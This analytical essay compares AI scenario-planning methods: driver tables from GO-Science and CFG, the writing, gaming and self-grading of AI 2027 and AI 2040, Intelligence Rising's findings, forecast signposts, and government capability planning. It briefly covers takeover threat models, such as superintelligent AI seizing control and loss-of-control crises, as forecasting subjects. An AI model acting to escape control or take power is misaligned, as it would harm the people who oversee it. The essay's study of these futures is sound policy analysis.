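Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, thinks scenario planning doesn't work for AI. In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), he accepts that it works well with one critical uncertainty, such as the price of oil. But he lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to self-driving cars, and says companies would have to follow 16,777,239 combinations, a figure he calculated with ChatGPT.

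The correct number of possible selections from the 24 technologies is 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, including the selection of none. The mistake is tiny, but the number greatly exaggerates the work involved. The technologies form 276 pairs, many of which will have no bearing on a given company's decision. Shell's 1971 scenarios also used more than one uncertainty.

The AI projects had very different numbers of combinations but finished with similar numbers of scenarios.

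| Project | Drivers | Possible combinations | Result | Main way of reducing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | 5 | 32 | 5 scenarios | Consistency checks and a vote |
| CFG | 9 | 512 | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | Four exclusions, then grouping |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 scenarios | Clusters of expert forecasts |
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | No combined scenarios | Each driver judged separately |
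| Korinek | 1 | 3 | 3 scenarios | None needed |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 9 abilities | 1,953,125 | 4 scenarios, 8 variants | One overall pace of progress |

The number of combinations alone did not make any of them unworkable. Even Kilian and colleagues' 15 million combinations contain only about 1,000 pairs of outcomes, which a team could judge in about 17 hours at one minute per pair.

Michel's better argument is that technologies can interact in ways nobody foresees. The AI projects partly support this. CFG considered 512 combinations and still assumed that an arms race would end in conflict until experts questioned it. More drivers would have helped only if one of them had been whether an arms race would end in conflict. The larger projects also relied heavily on votes, grouping or forecasts to reach a usable number, and another team making different choices could have reached different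 scenarios.

Some of these omissions could still be found and corrected. Anyone can see the lack of global cooperation in the first UK set by reading one row of its scores, and CFG's experts could object to war because it was explicit in the drafts. Michel also expects scenarios to be likely, but an unlikely one can expose a serious weakness in a plan.

He recommends that companies educate their staff, experiment with AI and keep adapting. That is sensible for choices that are easy to reverse, such as which chatbot to buy, but the university can't experiment with an examination hall, and a government can't try out a binding treaty for a month. For commitments like these, they still need a way to compare the futures in which the commitment would succeed or fail.

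## How do writers of a single AI timeline test it before publishing?

GO-Science and CFG chose their drivers before anyone wrote a story. Other writers start from the present, describe the next few months, and continue until they reach an ending. The best-known result is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. In it, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, and in one of two endings superintelligent AI takes control from humanity within a few years.

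A team with a single timeline tests it by redrafting it, playing parts of it as a game and asking outsiders to find faults, rather than by cutting down a set of combinations. It also claims more for its story than most scenario planners do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calls the story his team's best guess about the future, though he thinks these exact events are extremely unlikely.

### One year at a time

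Kokotajlo used the method in August 2021 for an essay, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most authors write stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. *Paid Help* does this with the regulator. Someone writing forwards has less reason to distort an actor's behaviour, because the ending is still open.

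Kokotajlo built the essay around numerical trends. Using another researcher's forecast of computing costs, he assumed that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would each cut the cost of training a large AI system tenfold between 2020 and 2025. A system that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 therefore costs $10 million in the essay's 2025.

Other parts came from asking how people would react to each year's events. Kokotajlo gives the example of chatbots in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. Once millions of people used chatbots, many would ask about the chatbots' feelings. Companies might train them to give dull answers, and users would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought of this without going year by year.

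But the writer of a timeline can't skip a year the way a team with eight cards can drop a card that makes no sense. Kokotajlo admits he often kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small think tank. The think tank's *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected short written futures, partly to check whether abstract views about AI could be turned into plausible, concrete stories. Writers drafted a story, asked for comments on its realism, revised it, and repeated this until the objections died down. Grace, for example, told Kokotajlo that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans got their news from social media, and he added a correction. AI Impacts also welcomed people who only wanted to criticise.

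This process can improve a story, but objections may also stop because the readers share the writer's assumptions. The project had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write, so it could not show which ones were missing.

The essay earned Kokotajlo a reputation for foresight, and Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the later scenario, calls him "shockingly accurate". The essay also contained mistakes. In it, Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election, and AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Kokotajlo later said the Diplomacy result had come sooner and in a less general form. He thinks dozens of people could have done as well if they had taken the time to write. One successful essay is weak evidence for the method, since its author also knew the field unusually well.

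### Making *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on *AI 2027* by themselves for the first couple of months, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean later joined them as authors. According to the scenario's short account of how it was written, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. Mercer's planners would have thrown away only a card at this point, but the team scrapped the whole draft and started again.

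The draft that became the published version dates from December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month, in the largest of several rounds of review. The team spent the next couple of months addressing the comments while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Reviewers therefore did most of their work before the final polish, which is the right order if good prose makes weak reasoning harder to notice.

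The reviewers acknowledged on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Anton Korinek, who built his own scenarios from a single driver. After publication, the team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

The team gives different figures for its tabletop exercises, the games it used to explore the story. The scenario's own account gives about 25, while the project's website gives both "more than a dozen" with hundreds of different people and over 30 runs in total. The figure of 25 best fits the hundreds of people, because 25 games with 8 to 14 players each would have 200 to 350 places, while 13 games would have at most 182.

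The work took far longer than the 2021 essay, which took about a month. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news at one point that five people had worked full-time for more than half a year, and at another that they had worked for a full year. That is two and a half to five years of work for one person.

Much of the effort went into separate forecasts of the main quantities. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, independently estimated when AI would reach certain abilities, how fast it would progress after that, and how much revenue AI companies would earn, so the story's dates and growth rates did not depend only on what its writers found convincing.

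The team had no comparable forecast for politics, so it asked people in Washington, including think-tank staff and congressional aides, and chose its best guess. In an earlier draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. When that didn't happen, the team wrote a future with almost no meaningful regulation. The scenario also has J. D. Vance winning the presidency in 2028, although Kokotajlo says he is very unsure that Vance will even run. Sun pointed out in the interview that much of the story depends on politics, so some of its most important steps had the least support.

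The team says it wrote the first ending, in which the race between companies and countries continues, without aiming for a particular outcome. It then wrote several versions of a second, more hopeful branch, which starts from roughly the same premises but in which development slows down. The writers knew roughly where they wanted this branch to finish, so they lost some of the protection that writing forwards had given them.

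### A game as a rough scenario

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of companies and governments, and the organisers describe a situation and decide what follows from each move. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen a copy, and AI is rapidly speeding up research on both sides.

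The organisers start there because they think major government intervention is unlikely before that point and hard to predict after it. This in effect fixes the outcomes of a few drivers, much as the university did in each row of its table, and the players supply the events. Together they produce a mini-scenario that the team can discard after an afternoon.

Playing a scenario differs from writing a card because no single writer controls all the actors. A player representing a government will try to protect its interests, even if this spoils someone else's story. Several people therefore apply Schoemaker's third check, whether the main actors would accept their position. If the university played *Paid Help*, one person could be the regulator, another the students' union and a third an AI company. If the regulator's player kept imposing a strict rule despite the court's ruling, the team would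 need a better reason for the regulator's inaction in the scenario.

Kokotajlo's favourite example of an unexpected move comes from a game in which players asked their advanced AI to invent a reliable lie detector. Nobody on the team had considered this technology. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made an agreement easier to trust. But the president also used the device to test his own staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

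The writers paused at the most difficult parts of 2027 to play such games, then used some of the ideas. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but wrote their own story instead. That was sensible, because a game can turn out oddly by chance or because a player wants to make it exciting.

How often something happens in these games is also weak evidence of how likely it is. Most runs end with superintelligence, but they all start with AI that is already better than people at programming. In a few, the conflict escalates to a third world war. A different starting point or set of players could change how often either outcome occurs.

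### What 43 games found

Intelligence Rising is an older game with published findings. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Two teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team may take two policy actions that it invents and divide its research effort among technologies on a fixed chart. The teams choose at the same time and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

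In the games, companies repeatedly promised to put safety first and secretly continued risky research. The side losing the race often attacked the leader before the leader could finish. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together, at least one of them usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the choice to delay releasing the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, but no team did so.

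The rules produced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind partly repeats that assumption. The players' refusal to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed a delay and, in at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked on AI or its governance or were training to. Still, players know that the game's world ends when the game does, and they have a victory condition to meet, so they risk less by gambling than a real company would.

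The evidence is also thin, because the three facilitators who supplied the findings had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also helped design the game, and they wrote the article with one other colleague. Players came mostly from the UK, the US and other Western countries, and many felt less comfortable playing China. The facilitators saw "China" take safety at least as seriously as "the United States", but this only shows how those players imagined China.

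Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and their list of patterns is still useful to writers as a set of questions. For example, a writer whose story includes an AI treaty can ask who would gain by breaking it and how the other parties would find out.

### The argument over dated steps

Kokotajlo defends detailed timelines mainly on the grounds that they make disagreement precise. If two people each write one, they can look for the first point where the stories differ. They may agree about the next three years, after which one expects an explosion in AI research and the other expects gradual economic change. Later events can show who was closer. The AI Futures Project has also made bets with sceptics. Diego Basch, for example, will win $100 if AI hasn't reached the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and will lose $100 if it has.

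Sun, writing for jasmi.news, summarises several critics' objections to the effect of the whole story. Some say that *AI 2027* hides how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make disaster look inevitable. Another, who writes as titotal, argues that errors in the team's model make its apparent certainty dangerous. Sun herself raised the familiar problem that each added step makes a story less likely.

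The reception of the 2021 essay shows that readers can accept each year of a timeline without noticing that it leads to a conclusion they reject. Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, but he found that part difficult to write, so he published only the years up to 2026. He later complained that people who expected such events to be 20 or more years away had read the essay and thought it seemed about right.

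He replies to the critics that *AI 2027* is one branch of a tree, and that he expects reality to resemble it broadly. That is reasonable, but it weakens his own case for precision. If broad resemblance counts as success, showing that one dated step was wrong matters little unless the authors said in advance how much depends on it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that a scenario doesn't show which details its authors are sure of, or which ones the rest of the story needs, and suggests adding this information in footnotes and supplements.

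Choosing the best guess at each step can also miss the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI progress stays fast and a 40 per cent chance that it stalls. If it stays fast, governments might respond in three equally likely ways, so each of those stories has a 20 per cent chance. If it stalls, there is a 90 per cent chance that governments do nothing, which gives that story a 36 per cent chance. A writer who starts by choosing fast progress, because it is more likely than a stall, will end up with one of the 20 per cent stories instead of the 36 per cent one.

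A best-guess timeline also tends to leave out surprises. If each year has a 20 per cent chance of a major surprise, the best guess for any single year is that there won't be one. But the chance of going ten years without one is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Writers can put some of the surprises back by rolling dice, or by running a game in which players act on their own ideas.

Kokotajlo worries more that publishing a story about a race could speed up the race. AI companies might quote it to investors, or use its account of Chinese competition to justify cutting corners on safety. He thinks they would find other excuses if *AI 2027* didn't exist, and that the public needs to know where AI may be heading. Nobody has measured either effect.

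### From forecast to recommendation

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Unlike the previous one, it describes what its authors think governments should do. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

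The post on scenario scrutiny argues that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor is ignoring an obvious opportunity to pursue its own interests. If the writer can't produce a believable story, the policy probably has a serious fault. For instance, someone who proposes making AI companies legally liable for harm would have to explain how liability helps when two companies are months apart in a race and one is unsure whether it can control its own AI.

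The test changed the authors' plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed did not exist. The pause and the lack of technology were each believable, but inconsistent with each other. The authors therefore added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, and made it a higher priority in their recommendations.

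As with *Paid Help*, a team can keep repairing a story it likes, in this case by adding helpful events until its policy succeeds. The authors accept that a plausible success story is only a minimum requirement, and that writing one can make people too attached to a single future. One reader commented that some leaders act on pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic than it looks.

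*AI 2040* also reverses the rule Kokotajlo set himself in 2021, because its authors worked towards an outcome they wanted. That suits a recommendation, and the French planners of *la prospective* did much the same. Readers should judge *AI 2040* by whether its path is possible and worth attempting, not as a second forecast from the same team.

### What each route misses

A table of drivers is poor at showing how actors' interests change as events unfold. While working on an earlier, unpublished scenario, Kokotajlo realised that companies falling behind in an AI race may suddenly call for safety rules, because rules would slow the leader. A table might include "strict regulation" as an outcome without showing who would demand it or when.

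A single timeline is less useful for futures that diverge from it early. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from roughly the same events, so neither applies if AI progress stalls before the branch. If those shared events had a 20 per cent chance of happening, adding more endings could not raise the total probability covered above 20 per cent. GO-Science's second set of scenarios avoids this problem because the pace of AI was one of its drivers.

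Kokotajlo hopes that other people will write the missing branches. The project's contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, and he thought most were poor. One moved too suddenly from normal life to an AI takeover, and in another, a speech by the Pope led to global governance. He may have been right to mark them down as implausible, but a judge who scores plausibility can also end up rejecting scenarios that differ from his own.

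The two approaches have also influenced each other. CFG gathered informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team, among others, so any similarity between their stories is not fully independent evidence for either.

A team could use the table to choose its starting points, then explore them with games. The university could hold one four-hour game for each of its three scenarios before the team writes the full narratives. With eight players in each game, that would take 96 person-hours. The team should invite some players who had no part in choosing the scenarios, and ask someone to write down every move that the cards didn't cover.

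## How well have the drivers chosen for AI held up?

GO-Science, CFG and the AI Futures Project all published early enough that some of their assumptions can now be checked against events. To check a driver this way, planners have to turn it into a question an outsider could answer, and decide in advance what each answer would mean for their scenarios.

### From driver to forecast question

A forecast question needs a measurable threshold, a date, and a source that settles the answer. "Open models become powerful" has none of these. CFG supplied the threshold of at least one open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. A planner could add the date and source by asking whether such a model will be available for download by 31 December 2027, according to Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI development, and CFG took its figures for past training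 runs from the same database.

The date matters because without one, something that hasn't happened yet could still happen later, so the answer can never be no. CFG's definitions of its nine core drivers contain no dates, and few include a source.

A threshold can also include a number and still be hard to measure. CFG counts the guardrails against misuse as having failed if, among other things, misuse of AI changes an election result by more than 3 per cent. Nobody could check that, because nobody knows what the result would have been without the AI. The threshold for automated research is hard to measure because it counts what AI agents could do for a company's research even if the company doesn't use them that way, so outsiders may find out late. CFG uses a test called RE-Bench as a stand-in, but it has only seven tasks, and CFG reports suspicions that one model's high score came mostly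 from a single task.

The university could write its own question about whether AI can do coursework. Every January, it would give markers ten long projects written by AI, mixed with students' work. The threshold would be nine passes out of ten, the date would be January 2030, and the source would be the university's examination board.

### What a signpost tells planners to do

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. For scenarios A and B and signpost S,

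odds of A against B after seeing S = odds before × P(S given A) ÷ P(S given B).

Suppose a planner wants to know whether the world is heading for *Plateau*, CFG's slowest scenario, or *Take-off*, its fastest. To use invented figures, AI agents able to triple the speed of research by 2028 might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing in *Take-off* and a 4 per cent chance in *Plateau*. Seeing them would multiply the odds of *Take-off* over *Plateau* by 20. Reaching a billion weekly users might have a 95 per cent chance in both scenarios, so it would not change the odds. Planners who refuse to use probabilities can still ask whether a signpost would surprise them in each scenario.

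When a signpost appears on time, planners keep the scenario and may bring forward the spending it calls for. If the signpost doesn't appear by its date, they usually revise the scenario, because the same events could still happen later. They drop a scenario once something it depends on can no longer happen before the end date. For example, the university would drop *Exams Anyway* if Parliament took away the regulator's power to set assessment rules. If AI passed the project trial in 2028, the university would have to drop its ghost scenario, and the present plan would lose its main assumption.

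A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. An examination hall takes four years from decision to opening, so opening one at the start of 2032 requires a decision by the start of 2028. The signpost on the *Exams Anyway* card is a consultation by the regulator, which might not open until later in 2028. The team needs an earlier signpost, such as a minister promising a rule.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose signposts of this kind for governments. Language models drafted the report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. In its two examples, planners should revise scenarios in which AGI arrives late if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both examples count only against slow scenarios, but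 a government also needs signposts that count against fast ones, such as a year in which the longest task AI can complete doesn't get longer. The signpost about automating AI research also depends on information that AI companies hold and, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, may not want to share.

### CFG's thresholds against the evidence

Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies describing their own products, so the table separates their claims from outside evidence. Several of the outside judgements come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). CFG treated the first four thresholds as core drivers and the fifth as a consequence of the others.

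| Threshold | Evidence | Met, unmet or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can make all AI research and development at least three times faster | Company claim: technical staff at the AI company Anthropic reported a median doubling of productivity in coding. Independent trial: experienced programmers were slower with early-2025 tools. Outside estimate: AI Futures Project put the gain for AI software research as a whole far below double. | Unmet in February 2026, unclear since |
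| The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one | Outside judgement: GO-Science says that America's lead is no longer uncontested and that China leads in open-weight models. It gives no lead in months. | Unclear |
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | Outside estimate: AI Futures Project put the top American companies within two months of one another. | Unmet in February 2026 |
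| The weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public | Outside estimates: CFG took 4.6 × 10²⁶ as the largest training run of 2024. AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had since gone far beyond the largest runs of early 2025. | Probably unmet in February 2026, unclear since |
| More than a billion people use AI every week | Company figure: ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, as cited by GO-Science. | Probably met, but without an independent count |

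METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the independent trial in the first row. The trial tested tools that are now old, so it is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The staff survey is more recent, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not show whether the threshold had been reached, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If coding takes a share *p* of research time and AI makes it *s* times faster, research as a whole goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding takes half the time, doubling its speed makes research only 1.33 times faster, and even instant coding would make research only twice as fast. To make research three times faster, AI has to speed up more than two-thirds of the work.

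For the second row, China's lag can differ from the gap between open and closed models, even though the leading open models are Chinese. The lag is shorter than the gap if a Chinese company has a better model that it hasn't released openly, and longer if an American company has a better model that it hasn't released at all. If a Chinese open model matches an American one released seven months earlier, and the American company had been using its model internally for four months before that, the American lead could be as much as 11 months. It could also be close to nothing if a Chinese company has a better model that it hasn't released openly.

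CFG set its open-weight threshold at 10²⁷ operations to stand for a powerful model, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. GO-Science says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its January 2025 system for a fraction of what Western competitors had spent. An open model could therefore become powerful enough for the misuse CFG worries about without crossing the threshold. Adding a second threshold for what the model can do would be safer.

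The driver CFG discarded, mass use of AI, is the one most likely to have crossed its threshold, which was a billion people. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to 800 million. If each was a different person, other AI systems would have needed only 200 million weekly users who didn't use ChatGPT to bring the total to a billion. Discarding the driver was still reasonable, because mass use would be likely in most of CFG's scenarios and so does little to distinguish them.

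### The UK's "more certain" drivers

In its first edition, GO-Science listed four predetermined elements, meaning changes it expected in the background of all five scenarios. The most advanced models would become more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms, and more services would incorporate machine learning.

The first has clearly held up. The second edition describes AI's development from passive chatbots to agents that plan and carry out longer tasks. AI has already passed the low end of the first edition's capability scale, where AI in 2030 would still be limited to "call and response". *AI Disappoints* sat at that end, so by 2026 it needed at least a revision. The second edition's lowest capability score describes AI in 2030 as substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

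As the first edition expected, a few large companies still dominate the frontier, according to GO-Science, which expects this to continue towards 2030. But the first edition's reason was that only a select group could afford to compete, and DeepSeek's low costs weakened that argument. The first edition also expected the leaders to catch up quickly with any advance in open models. That may be true of the leading companies, but this expectation left out the possibility that the advance would come from another country and change the balance between the two countries.

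A predetermined element needs an end date, just as a forecast question does. It was never safe to treat the dominance of a few companies at the frontier as predetermined for the whole period. In two of the first edition's scenarios, access to AI is at the most open end of the scale. GO-Science also wrote that the dominance of a few companies was likely "over the next few years" and could change later. In *Open Frontier*, a scenario from the second edition, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030.

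The expectation about harms is harder to check because GO-Science gave no measure for it. The second edition cites Anthropic's finding in 2025 that AI could substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. A count of frauds or cyberattacks would be better evidence than a company's judgement of risk. The spread of machine learning into services has continued, but GO-Science had called this "somewhat inevitable", so it was easy to predict.

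When GO-Science reviewed its critical uncertainties for the second edition, it decided that they still covered the main questions and made only small changes, such as moving limits on data and computing from the access driver to the capability driver. But it rewrote every scenario and all the evidence, so the drivers lasted longer than the scenarios built on them. That is encouraging for planners who spend time choosing drivers, but GO-Science was judging its own work, and headings as broad as "capability" and "safety" are unlikely to go out of date.

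### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so its authors could grade it more strictly. They gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged these paces within categories and then across them, and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

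The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors prefer to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing it uses. That is a fair reason, and averaging by category also gives a result less favourable to their scenario.

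The 65 per cent combines very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had annual revenue of about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the story.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the story's leading company reached in June.
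- The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Readers in April 2025 saw the faulty curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast they read, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research did worst, with a pace of 17 per cent. One of the graders explains on the website Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the authors decided, after METR's trial, that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Suppose they had first put it at 1.3 and expected 1.5 by the end of the year, then revised these to 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. The speed-up would have grown by the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original estimate of 1.3 it would show no growth.

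The authors also graded the story's descriptions and found most of them on pace, but these grades are weaker evidence. One description was already true when they published it, as they acknowledge. Another said that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real lead at two months or less. A reader objected that they hadn't said which company was ahead, so nobody can check the figure.

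The authors convert the pace into dates by stretching the timeline. In the story, the rapid climb to superintelligence runs from the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, to December 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the 21 months become 32, and the climb runs from December 2027 to mid-2029. At the median of 84 per cent, it would end in mid-2028. The authors also expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for that they estimate that the climb would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

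Their forecasts have since moved back towards the story. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In the later exchange on Second Thoughts, the grader adds that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and that valuations had roughly caught up with it. The team has also added revenue and research speed-up to its forecasting model, although its experience with the starting point shows how uncertain the speed-up is.

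Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which outside forecasters predicted the year's results. They expected a score of 88 per cent on the software test by December, but the best system reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score, but it did better than most of these forecasters on revenue.

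### Grading a path and judging a set

A single number for pace makes sense only if events follow the story's path at a different speed. If revenue runs ahead while research speeds up slowly, the world may be on another path, perhaps one in which AI is profitable long before it can improve itself, and stretching the story's dates wouldn't show this.

Vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, as Lifland acknowledges in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). A grader who just counts correct predictions will therefore reward vagueness. A better method is to compare each prediction with what other forecasters expected at the time, as with the software test.

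A set of scenarios can't be graded this way because at most one of several mutually exclusive futures can happen, so even a good set of five will contain at least four that don't. It is fairer to judge the set by whether events fell within the range it covered and whether anyone using it would have prepared for them. But a planner can meet the first criterion by adding scenarios until one fits. GO-Science says the real future will include elements of every scenario, which makes that criterion even easier to meet because hardly any event could then count against the set.

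Checking the drivers separately avoids this problem. Planners can check whether the actual outcome fell between each driver's two extremes, whether the driver varied enough to matter, and whether anything happened that no driver covered. By these tests, the lowest capability level in GO-Science's first set was too low, and CFG's drivers left out whether an arms race would lead to war.

With either kind of work, it helps to say beforehand what evidence would change the judgment. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its ratings. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as still open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade.

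### From scenarios to what a government can do

GO-Science says that departments across the UK government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is plausible, but GO-Science names no policy that changed as a result, so its claim doesn't show that using the scenarios changed any decisions.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues use scenarios to work out what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no axes, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rate government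 capabilities, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, against every scenario. A rater decides whether the capability is relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it, then scores its effectiveness and side effects.

Different governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious one might want only capabilities that help without doing severe harm, while another might prioritise protection against the worst cases. Under nearly every rule, the two highest-ranked capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that holds up, a government could begin with these before deciding how much risk it will accept.

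Mengesha and colleagues also report that scenarios in the same class differ about as much as the classes differ from each other, in how many irreplaceable capabilities they require. They infer that planners should pay more attention to the axes than to labels such as "cyber". The idea is reasonable, but the paper gives no figures or statistical test for it, and its design makes it hard to check:

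- The team chose scenarios to vary as much as possible within each class, so some of the variation is there by design.
- No axis appears in all four classes. A difference between loss of control and cyberattacks could come from the class or from the axes chosen for it.
- The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself.
- Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

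The comparison is also ambiguous. With about seven scenarios in each class, chance alone would make the variance of the class averages about one-seventh of the variance within classes. If the two variances were equal, the variance of the averages would be about seven times what chance predicts. Under the usual assumptions, that would happen by chance less than one time in 200, so it would be strong evidence that the labels matter. Equal figures would mean that the labels add nothing only if the paper had already adjusted for the number of scenarios.

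Some of the paper's other results favour the labels. The share of ratings in which governments would need a capability they couldn't improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. To show that axes matter more, the team would have to use the same axes in every class, use independent raters, and calculate how much of the variation the axes and the labels each explain.

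Mengesha and colleagues warn that a list of scenarios goes out of date. The United States drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, which kept shaping its list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to review the scenarios and ratings whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance, but their method doesn't supply those signposts. A government could start with thresholds like CFG's, provided it adds a date and a source to each.
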